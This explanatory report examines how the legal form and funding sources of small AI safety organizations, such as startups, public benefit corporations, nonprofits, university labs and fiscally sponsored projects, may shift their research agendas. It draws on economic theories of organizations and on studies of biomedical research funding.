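# Organizational form and research agenda drift in small AI safety organizations

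## The four organizational forms and what counts as drift

Small AI safety organizations are research groups, mostly of two to a few dozen people, that try to reduce the risk of serious harm from AI systems. Some test models for dangerous abilities. Others study interpretability (what happens inside a model as it works), control (ways to get safe use out of a model that may be untrustworthy), mathematical theory or policy. Customers, investors, governments and AI companies pay for some of this work, but philanthropy pays for much of it, largely through the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform for public grantmaking, lists 2025 totals for the main funders it covers that add up to roughly $566 million, with some double counting. About $409 million of that came from Coefficient. Most of Coefficient's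 money comes from the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

To survive, a small AI safety organization has to satisfy whoever pays it. This revenue pressure may pull its researchers away from the most important problems and toward ones that are easier to solve or sell. How this happens depends partly on the organization's legal form, which determines who can replace its leaders and whose money it can take.

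### Startups and public benefit corporations

A startup belongs to its shareholders, at first the founders and later also investors and staff. Shareholders elect the board, and the board hires and fires the chief executive, so founders who give up enough votes can lose control of the company. The startup can sell both products and shares. If it closes, it pays its creditors first, and shareholders divide anything left.

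A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a startup whose charter also names a public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects. The duty leaves directors wide discretion, since any informed and disinterested decision satisfies it unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares (in a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less). The company must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

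The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required two-thirds of the voting stock to approve a company becoming a PBC. That rule is no longer in the current code, so a company can become a PBC through the ordinary procedure for amending a charter, and shareholders can use the same procedure to drop the status. The PBC form therefore allows directors to turn down a lucrative contract for the sake of the mission, but it hardly forces them to. Founders who want a stronger commitment have to add it themselves, for example by creating a mission seat, a board seat reserved for a director with a mandate to put the mission first.

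Lévesque (2026) argues in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all end up resolving tensions in favor of financial interest, despite having three quite different structures. The argument relies on the enormous cost of training and running AI systems. A ten-person company that trains no large models has much lower costs, so it may not behave the same way.

### Independent nonprofits

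A nonprofit has no owners. It may earn a surplus but may not distribute it, and in the US it is usually a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Its board, which often picks its own successors, can dismiss the director. A funder does not have that power, but one that supplies most of the budget can have much the same effect by not renewing its funding.

Nonprofits can take grants, tax-deductible donations, government money and fees for services, but they cannot sell shares. A single nonprofit can draw on several kinds of funder. For example, the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 from foundations, a university research center and a fund supported by the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

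The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires a charity to dedicate its assets to exempt purposes, so on dissolution they pass to other exempt purposes or to government. Founders therefore cannot simply turn a charity into their company. In *Determination Letter 202547023* (2025), the IRS concluded that a charity no longer qualified for exemption after it gave its main operation to a company its founders owned and received nothing in return. Delaware also bars a nonprofit nonstock corporation from merging with a PBC. A charity can still transfer its operations for fair value. When OpenAI restructured as a PBC, its nonprofit was due an equity stake worth roughly $130 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025).

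### University labs

A university lab is a professor's research group and has no legal existence of its own. The university owns the equipment, employs the staff and receives the grants. It can also dismiss the professor, but tenure makes that difficult. A tenured professor has more protection from funders than a startup founder does, because the professor keeps their salary after losing a grant, though the lab's postdocs may lose their jobs.

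Labs take government and foundation grants, gifts, and company-sponsored research contracts. AI Forge, a current US government program, offers university-led teams about $1.5 million each for a year of work on subjects such as interpretability and control. Investors cannot buy a share of a lab. Lab members who want to commercialize an invention normally need a license from the university. The University of Southern California restricts one of its commercialization funds to projects built on intellectual property it owns, and in some cases lets awards offset the overhead it charges on company-sponsored research (USC, 2025).

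### Fiscally sponsored projects

Many foundations prefer or need to give to a charity, but setting one up takes time and money. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that lets other organizations use its status. It receives the grant, keeps a percentage, and runs payroll and accounts.

Fiscal sponsorship has several legal versions. *The Models*, a summary from a handbook that the attorney Gregory Colvin first published in 1993, labels them by letter. In Model A, the project is legally part of the sponsor, and its paid staff are generally the sponsor's employees. In Model C, the project is a separate legal entity, and the sponsor passes money to it as grants. In both, the sponsor keeps discretion and control over the funds until it spends or grants them.

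Model A matters most here because Ashgro's *FAQs* describe it as the usual arrangement at Ashgro, a sponsor that specializes in AI safety. The project lead becomes an Ashgro employee. The project is also subject to a charity's limits, so it cannot support candidates for office and can do only limited work to influence legislation. Nonprofit Quarterly explains that the project's assets and debts are legally the sponsor's. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship* describes even the sponsor's fee as an internal transfer from the project's fund to the sponsor's general fund.

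Sponsors' fees vary a good deal. Petkeviciute, Sattely and Squire (2023), in *Fiscal Sponsor Field Scan 2023*, surveyed 100 American sponsors and found that those offering only Model A charged 8% to 12% of revenue, while those offering only Model C charged 6% to 8%. Ashgro typically charges between 5% and 10%. Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* program, which has housed several AI safety groups, typically starts at 14%. On a $500,000 grant, a 5% fee is $25,000 and a 14% fee is $70,000, a difference of roughly a junior researcher's salary.

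The sponsor mostly leaves its power unused. Three-quarters of the sponsors in the survey gave project representatives no part in governance, yet projects typically keep their own name and make their own decisions about the mission. Northeastern University School of Law (2025) warns projects to check before signing, because some sponsors closely supervise activities and spending while others largely don't. A project can usually leave, as the evaluation group Apollo Research (2026) did to become a PBC. But the money it leaves behind belongs to a charity, and the rules against giving charitable assets away still apply.

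| Form | Who owns it | Who can dismiss its leaders | Money it can accept | If it closes or converts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup, including PBC | Shareholders | The board, which shareholders elect | Investment, sales, some grants | Shareholders keep what is left after debts |
| Independent nonprofit | Nobody | Its own board | Grants, donations, government money, fees; no sale of shares | Assets stay in charitable use; a company must pay fair value for them |
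| University lab | The university | The university, within tenure rules | Research grants, gifts, company-sponsored research | The university keeps equipment and inventions |
| Sponsored project (Model A) | The sponsor | The sponsor, as employer | Mostly grants and donations, through the sponsor | Funds stay with the sponsor or go to another charity |

### Form is not the same as money

The same person can fund both startups and nonprofits, so the table does not cleanly separate organizations that answer to customers from those that answer to donors. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, gives to nonprofits through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025. His investment firm also backed a $2.2 million round for Sequent, a London startup whose software searches for mathematical proofs that code obeys its safety rules (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s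 Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*).

Companies can also receive grants. Stanford Law School (2025) advises young businesses with a social purpose that charitable funders may support them without taking ownership, though with complications. The Kauffman Foundation says it can give to for-profit enterprises, but that federal law limits such grants and they can take longer. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving tells founders that it will consider PBCs with a charitable purpose, does not expect to fund other for-profit ventures, and is best placed to fund nonprofits. It also invests in companies and by default then donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its AI policy grants stay independent of any financial interest in those companies. A company with that kind of investor presumably feels less pressure to make a profit than one with a venture capital fund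 on its board.

Founders' plans also influence which form they choose. The London incubator Catalyze Impact, for example, let founders in its 2024/25 winter program choose between for-profit and nonprofit. A founder who already plans to build a product will tend to choose a company. If companies do more saleable research, their founders' original plans may fully explain the difference.

### Drift, learning and selection

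*Agenda drift* is a lasting change in what an organization works on that follows its sources of money more than its own view of what matters. A single contract taken to cover the rent does not count if the group then returns to its old problem. A change can be drift even if the new work is no worse than the old, since a funder's judgment may be better than the researchers'.

*Learning* is a change of agenda caused by new evidence about which problems matter or can be solved. It is the main alternative explanation to drift, and a healthy research group should do it often. The two can look identical from outside, especially because a group that has drifted has an incentive to describe the change as learning. Timing and the behavior of other groups help to distinguish them. If university labs with secure grants abandon a method in the same months as a startup that is short of cash, evidence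 about the method is the more likely cause.

*Selection* can shift the agenda of the whole field even if no group changes its own, because funding determines which organizations start and survive. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes helping to create missing organizations as part of the funder's job, and reports a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research group. The grant is two and a half times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give in total in 2026. Sponsors also filter projects, and those in the 2023 survey turned away about one for every two they accepted.

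Competition for funding does not have to favor work that sells. In *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders, Coefficient Giving asks for people pursuing social good "that the markets won't provide on their own." A donor with that aim steers the field away from commercial work.

The complaint that funding steers researchers to "tractable but less important" problems combines two claims that need separate evidence. Tractability is how much progress a given amount of work can be expected to bring, and importance is how much solving the problem would reduce serious harm. Moving to an easier problem can make sense even if it is less important. Suppose that solving problem A would remove 10 units of harm and a year's work has a 1% chance of solving it, while solving problem B would remove 2 units and a year's work has a 20% chance. The expected benefit is 0.1 units for A and 0.4 for B, so a group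 that switches from A to B quadruples its expected contribution. Ease of sale is a separate matter, since customers sometimes pay for work on problems that nobody can solve.

Results, and how quickly they come, give some evidence of tractability, but researchers disagree about importance, and so do their funders. According to Manifund, Tallinn's priorities include restrictions on AI such as off-switches and data center certification. The Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic favors work on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them, and the OpenAI Foundation's priorities include biosecurity and AI's effects on young people. An outsider can identify and date a change of topic from papers, job advertisements and grant applications. Whether the change lost anything of value depends on whose ranking of the risks is right, so the evidence for a change will nearly always be firmer than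 the evidence for a loss.

### Five questions for a case history

Five questions keep these explanations apart when looking at a particular organization:

1. What was the stated agenda?
2. Who paid?
3. What financial event occurred?
4. What changed afterwards?
5. What else could explain the change?

Tern is a hypothetical group of five researchers housed at a fiscal sponsor. In 2023 they publish a plan to detect deception from a model's internal activity. One foundation gives them $600,000 a year, of which the sponsor keeps 8%. In March 2025 the foundation declines to renew the grant. Tern becomes a public benefit corporation (PBC) and raises $2 million from a venture capital fund. A year later, four of the five researchers are building a tool that stops customer-service chatbots from leaking private data, and Tern has stopped publishing papers on deception.

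Tern may well have left its old problem because of what it learned, although the events described so far look like plain drift. In January 2025, two months before the refusal, its own experiments had shown its detector failing on larger models, and two university groups with secure grants dropped the same method that spring. But the failure of a deception detector is no evidence that data leaks matter more, so it does little to explain why Tern moved to data leaks. A February 2025 memo proposing a different kind of detector would strengthen the case for drift, while one arguing that data leaks were the bigger danger would weaken it.

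If Tern had turned the investors down and closed, there would be no change of agenda to record, and a survey of the surviving groups a year later would include only those whose work someone wanted to fund. None of this shows whether the chatbot tool is worth less than the deception research. Someone worried mainly about AI systems escaping human control would probably say it is, while a privacy regulator might well disagree.

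## What economic theory predicts

Nobody in the Tern example ordered the researchers to stop studying deception. Four theories from economics and the study of organizations describe how money could change a group's work without such an order. Each proposes a different cause: who may keep the profits, what funders can measure, who chooses the projects, and how much a group depends on a single source of money. None was written about AI safety, so applying them takes some interpretation.

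### A profit ban as a promise of quality

In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that nonprofits have an advantage where buyers or donors can't tell whether they got what they paid for. Parents who pay a nursery in advance, for example, can't easily check whether it hires cheaper and less competent teachers. A nonprofit nursery has less reason to cheat them because nobody who runs it can keep the savings as profit.

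*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) models this idea. A founder sells a service at a fixed price, then decides how good to make it. Higher quality costs more money, but skimping hurts the founder's reputation or conscience. The buyer can't prove poor quality in court. A company's owner can keep the leftover money, while a nonprofit's founder can spend it only on perks such as better offices or longer holidays, which are worth less than cash.

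Suppose a group charges a fixed fee to test an AI model for dangerous abilities, and the client can't judge how thorough the testing was. The first extra day of testing costs the group $1,000, and each further day costs $1,000 more than the day before. Skipping a day hurts the founder's reputation and conscience as much as losing $4,000 would. If the group is a company, the founder stops after four days, because the fifth would cost $5,000. If it is a nonprofit, the founder can take the savings only as perks. A founder who values a dollar of perks at 50 cents experiences the cost of the fifth day as a loss of only $2,500, and continues testing through day eight.

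In symbols, *c′(q)* is the cost of the next unit of quality, *b* is the founder's non-cash loss from leaving that unit out, and *δ* is the value to the founder of a dollar spent on perks. The company chooses the quality at which *c′(q) = b*, and the nonprofit chooses the quality at which *δc′(q) = b*. Since *δ* is below 1 and each unit of quality costs more than the last, the nonprofit chooses higher quality.

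The theory predicts that startups will cut more corners than the other three forms on work that clients can't check. A PBC does no better than an ordinary company unless its founders care more (a higher *b*), because its shareholders can still take profits. University labs and sponsored projects normally sit inside nonprofits, so the ban on distributing profits covers them too. The ban works only if the founder can't collect the money and then convert to a company, so the rules on giving away charitable assets matter.

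Critics dispute how widely the argument applies. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and objects to comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers would personally gain from cheating. The testing example shows why this comparison can mislead. If the nonprofit's founder loses only $1,500 for each skipped day, perhaps because no competitor would exploit a bad reputation, the nonprofit stops the checks after three days, one fewer than at the company. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* accepts Hansmann's reasoning for donors but not for customers. Evidence from hospitals is hard to interpret, partly because quality that courts can't verify is also hard for researchers to measure.

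A bigger limitation is that the model addresses how well a group does a job, while agenda drift is about which job it takes. Glaeser and Shleifer write that donors who fund a particular project are "best thought of as customers." A trustworthy nonprofit gives such donors the project they wanted. If they wanted a less important project, the ban on distributing profits only makes the group deliver it more reliably.

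### Rewarding what can be measured

Some school reformers want to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents expect teachers to respond by drilling basic skills and neglecting curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when teachers would respond this way.

A safety researcher can face the same choice. Some of the week might go into raising a score on a public benchmark, and the rest into asking whether the benchmark measures anything dangerous. A funder sees the score easily and the other work hardly at all. Let *B₁* be the value to the funder of one more unit of the measured work, *B₂* the value of one more unit of the unmeasured work, and *k* the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. If the measure is accurate, the best reward per unit of measured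 work is

*w = B₁ − kB₂*

Suppose *B₁* = 3 and *B₂* = 5. If the tasks don't compete for time, *k* is 0 and the funder should pay the full 3. If each unit of measured work displaces half a unit of the other work, the best reward falls to 0.5. If it displaces a full unit, the best reward is −2, which means the funder should penalize the benchmark work. *k* can also be negative, when one task helps the other. For example, a tool built for a customer may produce data that the research needs. If each unit of tool-building adds half a unit of research, the best reward rises to 5.5.

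In the paper's notation, *k* is *C₁₂/C₂₂*, a ratio of second derivatives of *C*, the worker's personal cost of effort. The full formula also divides the reward by 1 + *rσ²*(*C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂*), where *r* is the worker's dislike of risk and *σ²* is the noise in the measure, so the reward should be weaker when the measure is noisier.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus if three assumptions hold. The first is that people enjoy working up to a point, so they do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus. This seems a fair assumption for researchers who chose the field out of concern about AI. The other two are that effort on the measured work comes directly out of effort on the unmeasured work, and that the project is worthless without the unmeasured part. Practice in some industries fits this result. In the electronic components industry, the difficulty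 of measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor of whether a firm used its own sales staff or independent representatives.

The paper also offers two remedies. One is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that strong rewards for the first don't draw effort away from the second. A startup could pay its product team by sales and its researchers a flat salary, although a group of five may be too small to split. The other remedy is to forbid side activities, especially when the main work is hard to measure. A grantmaker may therefore be right to bar grantees from consulting, even if the consulting is useful, because it could take too much of their time.

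Revenue is easy to measure, so the theory predicts that startups face the strongest pull toward work with easily measured results. A nonprofit or sponsored project whose grant depends on milestones faces a similar pull, as does a postdoc whose next job depends on publications. Tenure and unrestricted grants weaken this pull. The theory therefore implies that funding terms matter more than legal form.

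### Who chooses the project

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) compares universities, where scientists choose their own approach, with firms, where the owner can choose for them. Scientists value that freedom, so firms have to pay them more to give it up.

Their basic model has five symbols:

- *p* is the chance that a scientist succeeds by taking the practical approach, the one that leads toward a product.
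- *V* is the value of success.
- *α* is the chance that the scientist would prefer the practical approach anyway. The alternative contributes nothing to the product.
- *R* is the salary a scientist accepts in return for complete freedom.
- *z* is the extra pay that would compensate a scientist for having to take the less appealing approach.

A university pays *R* and gets the practical approach only some of the time, so its expected gain is *αpV − R*. A firm always gets it. But the firm hires before anyone knows which approach the scientist will prefer, so it must add *(1 − α)z* to every salary, and its expected gain is *pV − R − (1 − α)z*. The firm's advantage is the difference between the two, *(1 − α)(pV − z)*. Directed work therefore pays better exactly when

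*pV > z*

Suppose *R* is $100,000, *z* is $300,000, *α* is one half and *p* is 10%. The firm's salary is then $250,000. For a late-stage project worth $10 million, *pV* is $1 million, and the firm expects to gain $750,000 while the university expects to gain $400,000. For an early-stage project worth $2.4 million, *pV* is $240,000. The firm would expect to lose $10,000 and so would not start it, while the university would expect to gain $20,000.

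Early-stage ideas have a low *V* because so much can still go wrong. A drug may be worth $10 billion once it passes all ten stages, but if it has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the other nine after the first, then passing the first is worth about $10 million.

The result depends heavily on *z*, and the evidence for a large *z* is mixed. Aghion and colleagues rely on the economist Scott Stern, who compared several job offers made to the same biologists and found a pay gap of roughly 20% to 30%. With a 25% gap, *z* in the example would be $50,000, and the firm would win the early-stage project too. Aghion and colleagues reply that biologists who consider both kinds of job probably mind being directed least, and that others might refuse to work for a firm at any salary. Firms must also pay the managers who direct the research.

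Freedom is worth more when a detour can open a new field. Suppose a scientist who leaves the practical approach has a 2% chance of starting a new line of research worth $20 million. The detour then has an expected value of $400,000, which raises the threshold for directed work from $300,000 to $700,000. The firm ignores such offshoots because they are too far from a product to cover its higher salaries. Moving to a firm too soon can also hurt the original project. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a project has the highest expected payoff if it spends its first three of eight stages in a university. If it moves to a firm after one stage, its chance of success drops from 7.8% to 4.4% because the firm hires fewer scientists.

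*The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, a later paper by Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, uses this model to predict that private researchers will concentrate on late-stage projects that lead to patents, and academics on longer lines of work. By the same reasoning, AI safety startups would stay close to a product and university labs would explore more widely. A startup may also give its researchers more freedom at first and then direct them more closely as a sale approaches. The prediction is less clear for independent nonprofits and sponsored projects. Their leaders don't profit from directing staff, which favors freedom, but a director with a strong research vision may direct staff as firmly as a startup founder would.

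The model leaves out the conflict between profit and social value, which matters most here. In the model, an idea's owner can capture its full value, so the firm's most profitable project is also the most valuable one. But much of the benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe would go to people who never paid for the research. A firm would count only what customers pay, so it might direct its staff away from the most important problem. University scientists who are free to choose their own projects may also neglect that problem, because they may prefer an elegant puzzle.

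### Dependence on whoever pays

*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) offers a broader theory, with case studies of Israeli managers and American defense contractors. Organizations depend on outsiders for the money and other resources they need to survive, which makes outside control "both possible and almost inevitable." According to *Resource Dependence Perspective*, a short summary of the book by Talking About Organizations, managers' decisions have far more to do with handling these relationships than with what would objectively work best.

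In this theory, a grantmaker that supplies most of an organization's budget has the same kind of power over it as a customer that supplies most of its revenue. Independence depends on how concentrated the money is, so a startup with fifty small customers could be more independent than a charity with one large donor. Because so much of the field's philanthropy comes from Coefficient Giving, the theory predicts that many nonprofits will follow its priorities closely. A tenured professor is less exposed to funders than the lab's postdocs are, and a sponsored project depends on its sponsor as well as its funders.

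Pfeffer and Salancik describe two ways organizations can resist outside pressure. They can use politics to change their surroundings, and they can form ties with other organizations to reduce uncertainty. For example, a safety group might lobby for public research money or join a larger institute.

The theory is hard to test because it fits both a group that changes its agenda to please a donor and one that finds other donors so it can keep its agenda. It also has no equation relating the degree of dependence to the amount of change. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) responds to the criticism that the theory is little more than an appealing metaphor. In AI safety, the theory can be tested if researchers name the funder and the expected change in advance.

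### A ten-person payroll

An example shows how dependence could change a group's agenda. The group has ten staff, who cost $200,000 each, or $2 million a year in total. Research earns nothing, but each person who moves to product work brings in $400,000. If grants fall from $1.2 million to $0.4 million, the shortfall grows from $800,000 to $1.6 million, and the number of people who must move rises from two to four. If *G* is the grant income in millions, the number of people who must move is *(2 − G)/0.4*, rounded up.

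Product work leaves the group with fewer researchers than full funding would, but more than its grants alone would support. Each person on product work covers their own salary and one researcher's. With $1.2 million in grants, the group has eight researchers, compared with ten if it were fully funded and six if it relied on grants alone. With $0.4 million in grants, product work raises the number of researchers from two to six.

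But donors may react to the new income. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, donors who give general support withdraw a dollar for each dollar a nonprofit earns elsewhere, because their gifts do less to improve quality at a group that already has money. Here the first $800,000 of sales would cut grants from $1.2 million to $0.4 million. Two more people would then have to move, their sales would end the grants altogether, and the group would settle at five people on each side. This response is extreme. Studies of government funding in the US generally find that it displaces some private giving, but less than a dollar for each dollar.

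Now suppose customers will pay for the important research itself, also at $400,000 per researcher. Ten researchers bring in $4 million, which is enough to pay everyone without grants. Moving someone to product work would earn nothing extra, so the group no longer has to choose between revenue and importance.

The group could survive on much less, needing $200,000 per researcher with no grants or $160,000 with $0.4 million in grants. At those prices, an owner who wants the largest profit would still move people to product work, because it pays $400,000, but a nonprofit director could leave all ten on research. Legal form can therefore affect the agenda even when survival is not in doubt.

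### Amoral drift

Founders willing to accept lower profits for the sake of the mission may eventually have to answer to shareholders who aren't. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call public companies' tendency to shed their social commitments over time *amoral drift*. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains their argument and applies it to AI companies.

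Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by doing something harmful. One shareholder would gain $1,000 from the sale but would give up $5,000 to prevent the harm if the decision were theirs alone. With thousands of other shareholders, the chance that this person's choice decides the outcome might be one in 100,000. The harm then counts for only five cents in the decision, so the shareholder sells, and the others reason the same way. A board that wants to keep control adopts the harmful policy before a bidder appears. Many directors also believe they have a duty to maximize shareholder value, which can produce the same result without a bidder.

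Hart and Zingales suggest protecting the mission in the charter, giving some shares extra votes, or creating an entrenched board like a charitable foundation's. These measures take power from ordinary shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic similarly limited their shareholders' power but remained exposed to "superstakeholders," meaning employees, suppliers and others with a large stake in future profits. After OpenAI's nonprofit board fired chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, pressure from Microsoft and the staff led to his reinstatement.

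Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, is also skeptical of formal protections. Whoever provides capital or computing power can influence directors without holding a vote, and even a director devoted to the public interest may give in if the company would otherwise fail. A mission seat gives its holder a vote but no funding to offer the company. Weiss adds that outside directors may understand the risks less well than the founders do, and that an unusual structure may put off investors and staff.

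The takeover argument doesn't apply well to small safety startups, because their shares don't trade publicly and an investor who owns a fifth of the company can see that their vote matters. The danger from superstakeholders seems more relevant. A startup's staff may hold stock options, and an AI company may be its investor, its largest customer and its source of model access. Nonprofits, university labs and sponsored projects may also depend on an AI company for model access or computing power.

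### Observations that would tell the theories apart

A startup that loses a grant and moves researchers to a product fits nearly all of these explanations, so comparisons in which only one thing changes are more informative.

| What changes or differs | Result to look for | Theory it would support |
|---|---|---|
| A nonprofit and a company sell the same hard-to-check safety test on the same terms | Experts who repeat the test find the nonprofit's work more thorough | Profit ban |
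| A funder drops its milestones but keeps the grant the same size | Researchers return to work that is harder to measure | Measured and unmeasured tasks |
| A research idea comes close to a saleable product | Startup managers take over project choice, while university labs keep exploring offshoots | Control over scientists |
| The largest funder changes its priorities but not its grant sizes or reporting rules | Groups that rely on it change topic, while groups with several funders don't | Resource dependence |
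| A company gives a supplier or its staff a large stake in future profits | Its decisions shift toward growth, although its board and voting rules stay the same | Amoral drift, superstakeholder version |

Selection could also produce some of these patterns. Aghion and colleagues cite a study by Kaplan, Sensoy and Stromberg that followed 49 companies backed by venture capital from their first business plans until three years after they went public. Only one changed its core line of business. If safety startups change their core work as rarely, investors influence the field mainly by choosing which plans to fund. But all 49 companies survived long enough to go public, so the study can't show how often struggling startups change direction. A fair test would start with every group that sought funding, including those that never got it.

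## Experiments and comparisons on how funding terms change research

To find out whether funding terms change what scientists work on, economists compare similar scientists who have different funders. Most of these comparisons come from biomedicine, which has large public funders, decades of records and widely accepted measures of success such as patient survival.

### Longer terms and freedom to fail

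In 1980 Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised dropping the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all the effort into the third anyway, and in 2007 shared a Nobel Prize for the work that grew out of it. Capecchi later wrote that the NIH would have stopped paying if the experiments had still been failing when the grant ran out.

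Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested whether scientists take more risks in their research when their funder tolerates failure. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years, pays for a specific project and is hard to renew after poor results. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a nonprofit, funds people instead of projects. It usually appoints them for five years, renews most of them at least once and lets them change direction when an idea fails. Scientists it drops get two more years of funding while they look for another funder. The first review is also lenient. Scientists' recent achievements had no detectable effect on whether HHMI renewed them the first time, but did affect the second renewal.

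Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who worked in the same fields but had to win grants elsewhere, especially from the NIH. Dropping people with no good match in the other group left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. HHMI tends to pick scientists who are already doing well, so a simple comparison would overstate the effect of its funding. To correct for this, the researchers estimated each person's chance of selection from their earlier hit papers, NIH funding, career stage and other characteristics. They gave more weight to the prize winners who looked most like HHMI appointees, then compared how much each group's output changed.

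HHMI appointment raised the number of papers by 39%, the number among the most-cited 5% by 55%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 97%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. The increase in flops suggests that they took more risks, because picking better scientists should have produced more hits but not more flops. Their topics also changed. The keywords on their papers were newer, and overlapped with those on their own earlier papers about 10% less than prize winners' keywords did with theirs.

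These gains began to appear only four or five years after appointment. For the first three years, the two groups' output was about the same, so a funder that evaluated the program at the end of a three-year grant would have concluded that it made no difference.

The study's main weakness is that HHMI scientists got longer terms, more freedom, better feedback and generous budgets all at once. Per dollar, they published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists. The study therefore can't show that lengthening a grant from three years to five, with nothing else changed, would make its holder more adventurous. HHMI's selectors may also have been good at spotting people who were about to branch out anyway.

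Newer research suggests that the effect depends on career stage. According to *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025), Veugelers and colleagues found in 2022 that early-career scientists who won European Research Council grants were more likely to pursue risky research than applicants who lost, but they found no such effect among advanced researchers. They also found that the selection process penalized risky proposals, so the council turned away some of the applicants most inclined to take risks, then encouraged risk among the winners. The NIH may also penalize risky proposals. Its reviewers gave HHMI scientists' applications worse scores than the prize winners', although scientists with HHMI money may have put less work into applying.

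### Research that takes years to prove

A company that develops a cancer drug usually has to show that patients who take it live longer. This doesn't take long for patients with advanced cancer. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two trials of prostate cancer treatments. A biotechnology company funded a three-year trial for patients whose cancer had spread, while the government's National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial for patients with early, localized cancer.

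To see whether this was typical, Budish and colleagues collected records of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. They counted nearly 12,000 trials open to patients with metastatic cancer, about 10% of whom survive five years, but only about 6,000 for localized cancer, which about 70% survive that long. Recurrent cancers, which have very poor survival prospects, had more than 17,000 trials. Only about 500 trials tested ways to prevent cancer. Roughly adjusting for the life-years lost to each stage hardly changed the pattern.

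This doesn't yet show that companies neglect slow research. Early cancers may offer fewer promising ideas, and even a funder who cared only about patients would prefer quick results to slow ones. Two further tests address these objections:

- For some cancers, regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for survival and gives an answer sooner. Among these cancers, longer survival no longer went with less research. A shortage of ideas therefore seems unlikely to explain the overall pattern.
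- Public funders also ran fewer trials where survival was longer, but the drop was significantly steeper for private funders.

All six drugs that US regulators had approved to prevent cancer relied on surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials, which fits the same explanation. Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the delays, worth about $89 billion at $100,000 per year.

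The study can't separate the effects of impatient managers and patents on the gap. A US patent lasts 20 years, and companies often file for one long before they have a product to sell. If a company files on the day its trial begins, a three-year trial leaves 17 years of protected sales and an 18-year trial leaves two, so even a patient company would avoid the longer trial. The estimate of lost life-years also depends on assuming that quicker trials would have led to about as much extra research and survival as they did for cancers with surrogate endpoints, because nobody can directly observe treatments that were never developed.

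Still, this is unusually good evidence that private money can steer research away from important work, because the value of extending life is fairly uncontroversial, even among people who disagree about which research is most elegant or original.

### The cost of changing topic

Scientists usually propose their own topics to the NIH, but the agency sometimes sets aside money and calls for proposals on a topic it has chosen. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these calls to estimate how much it costs to get scientists to change topics. The data cover 453 calls from 2006 to 2009, typically worth $2 million to $3 million each. Myers measured how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier work, then examined how that similarity and the money on offer affected whether the scientist applied.

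Similarity mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the study, being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Changing a scientist's direction by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small change, took four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year, according to an earlier abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The published abstract omits this figure and describes the amount only as substantial.

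Myers also found that the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. The study's main weakness here is that scientists can apply for a grant without changing topic. They can describe old work in the language of a new call, and those who win the money may still spend part of it on the old work. Another weakness is that the NIH didn't choose its topics at random.

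Scientists have good reason to be cautious about switching topics. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that the further researchers move from their previous work, the less impact their new work has. The study covered 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents from 1985 to 2015 (Nature Asia, 2025). Large moves made papers harder to publish and less likely to rank among the most-cited 5%. Papers about COVID-19 generally drew more attention than other work during the pandemic, but those by scientists from distant fields did markedly worse than those by scientists who had moved less.

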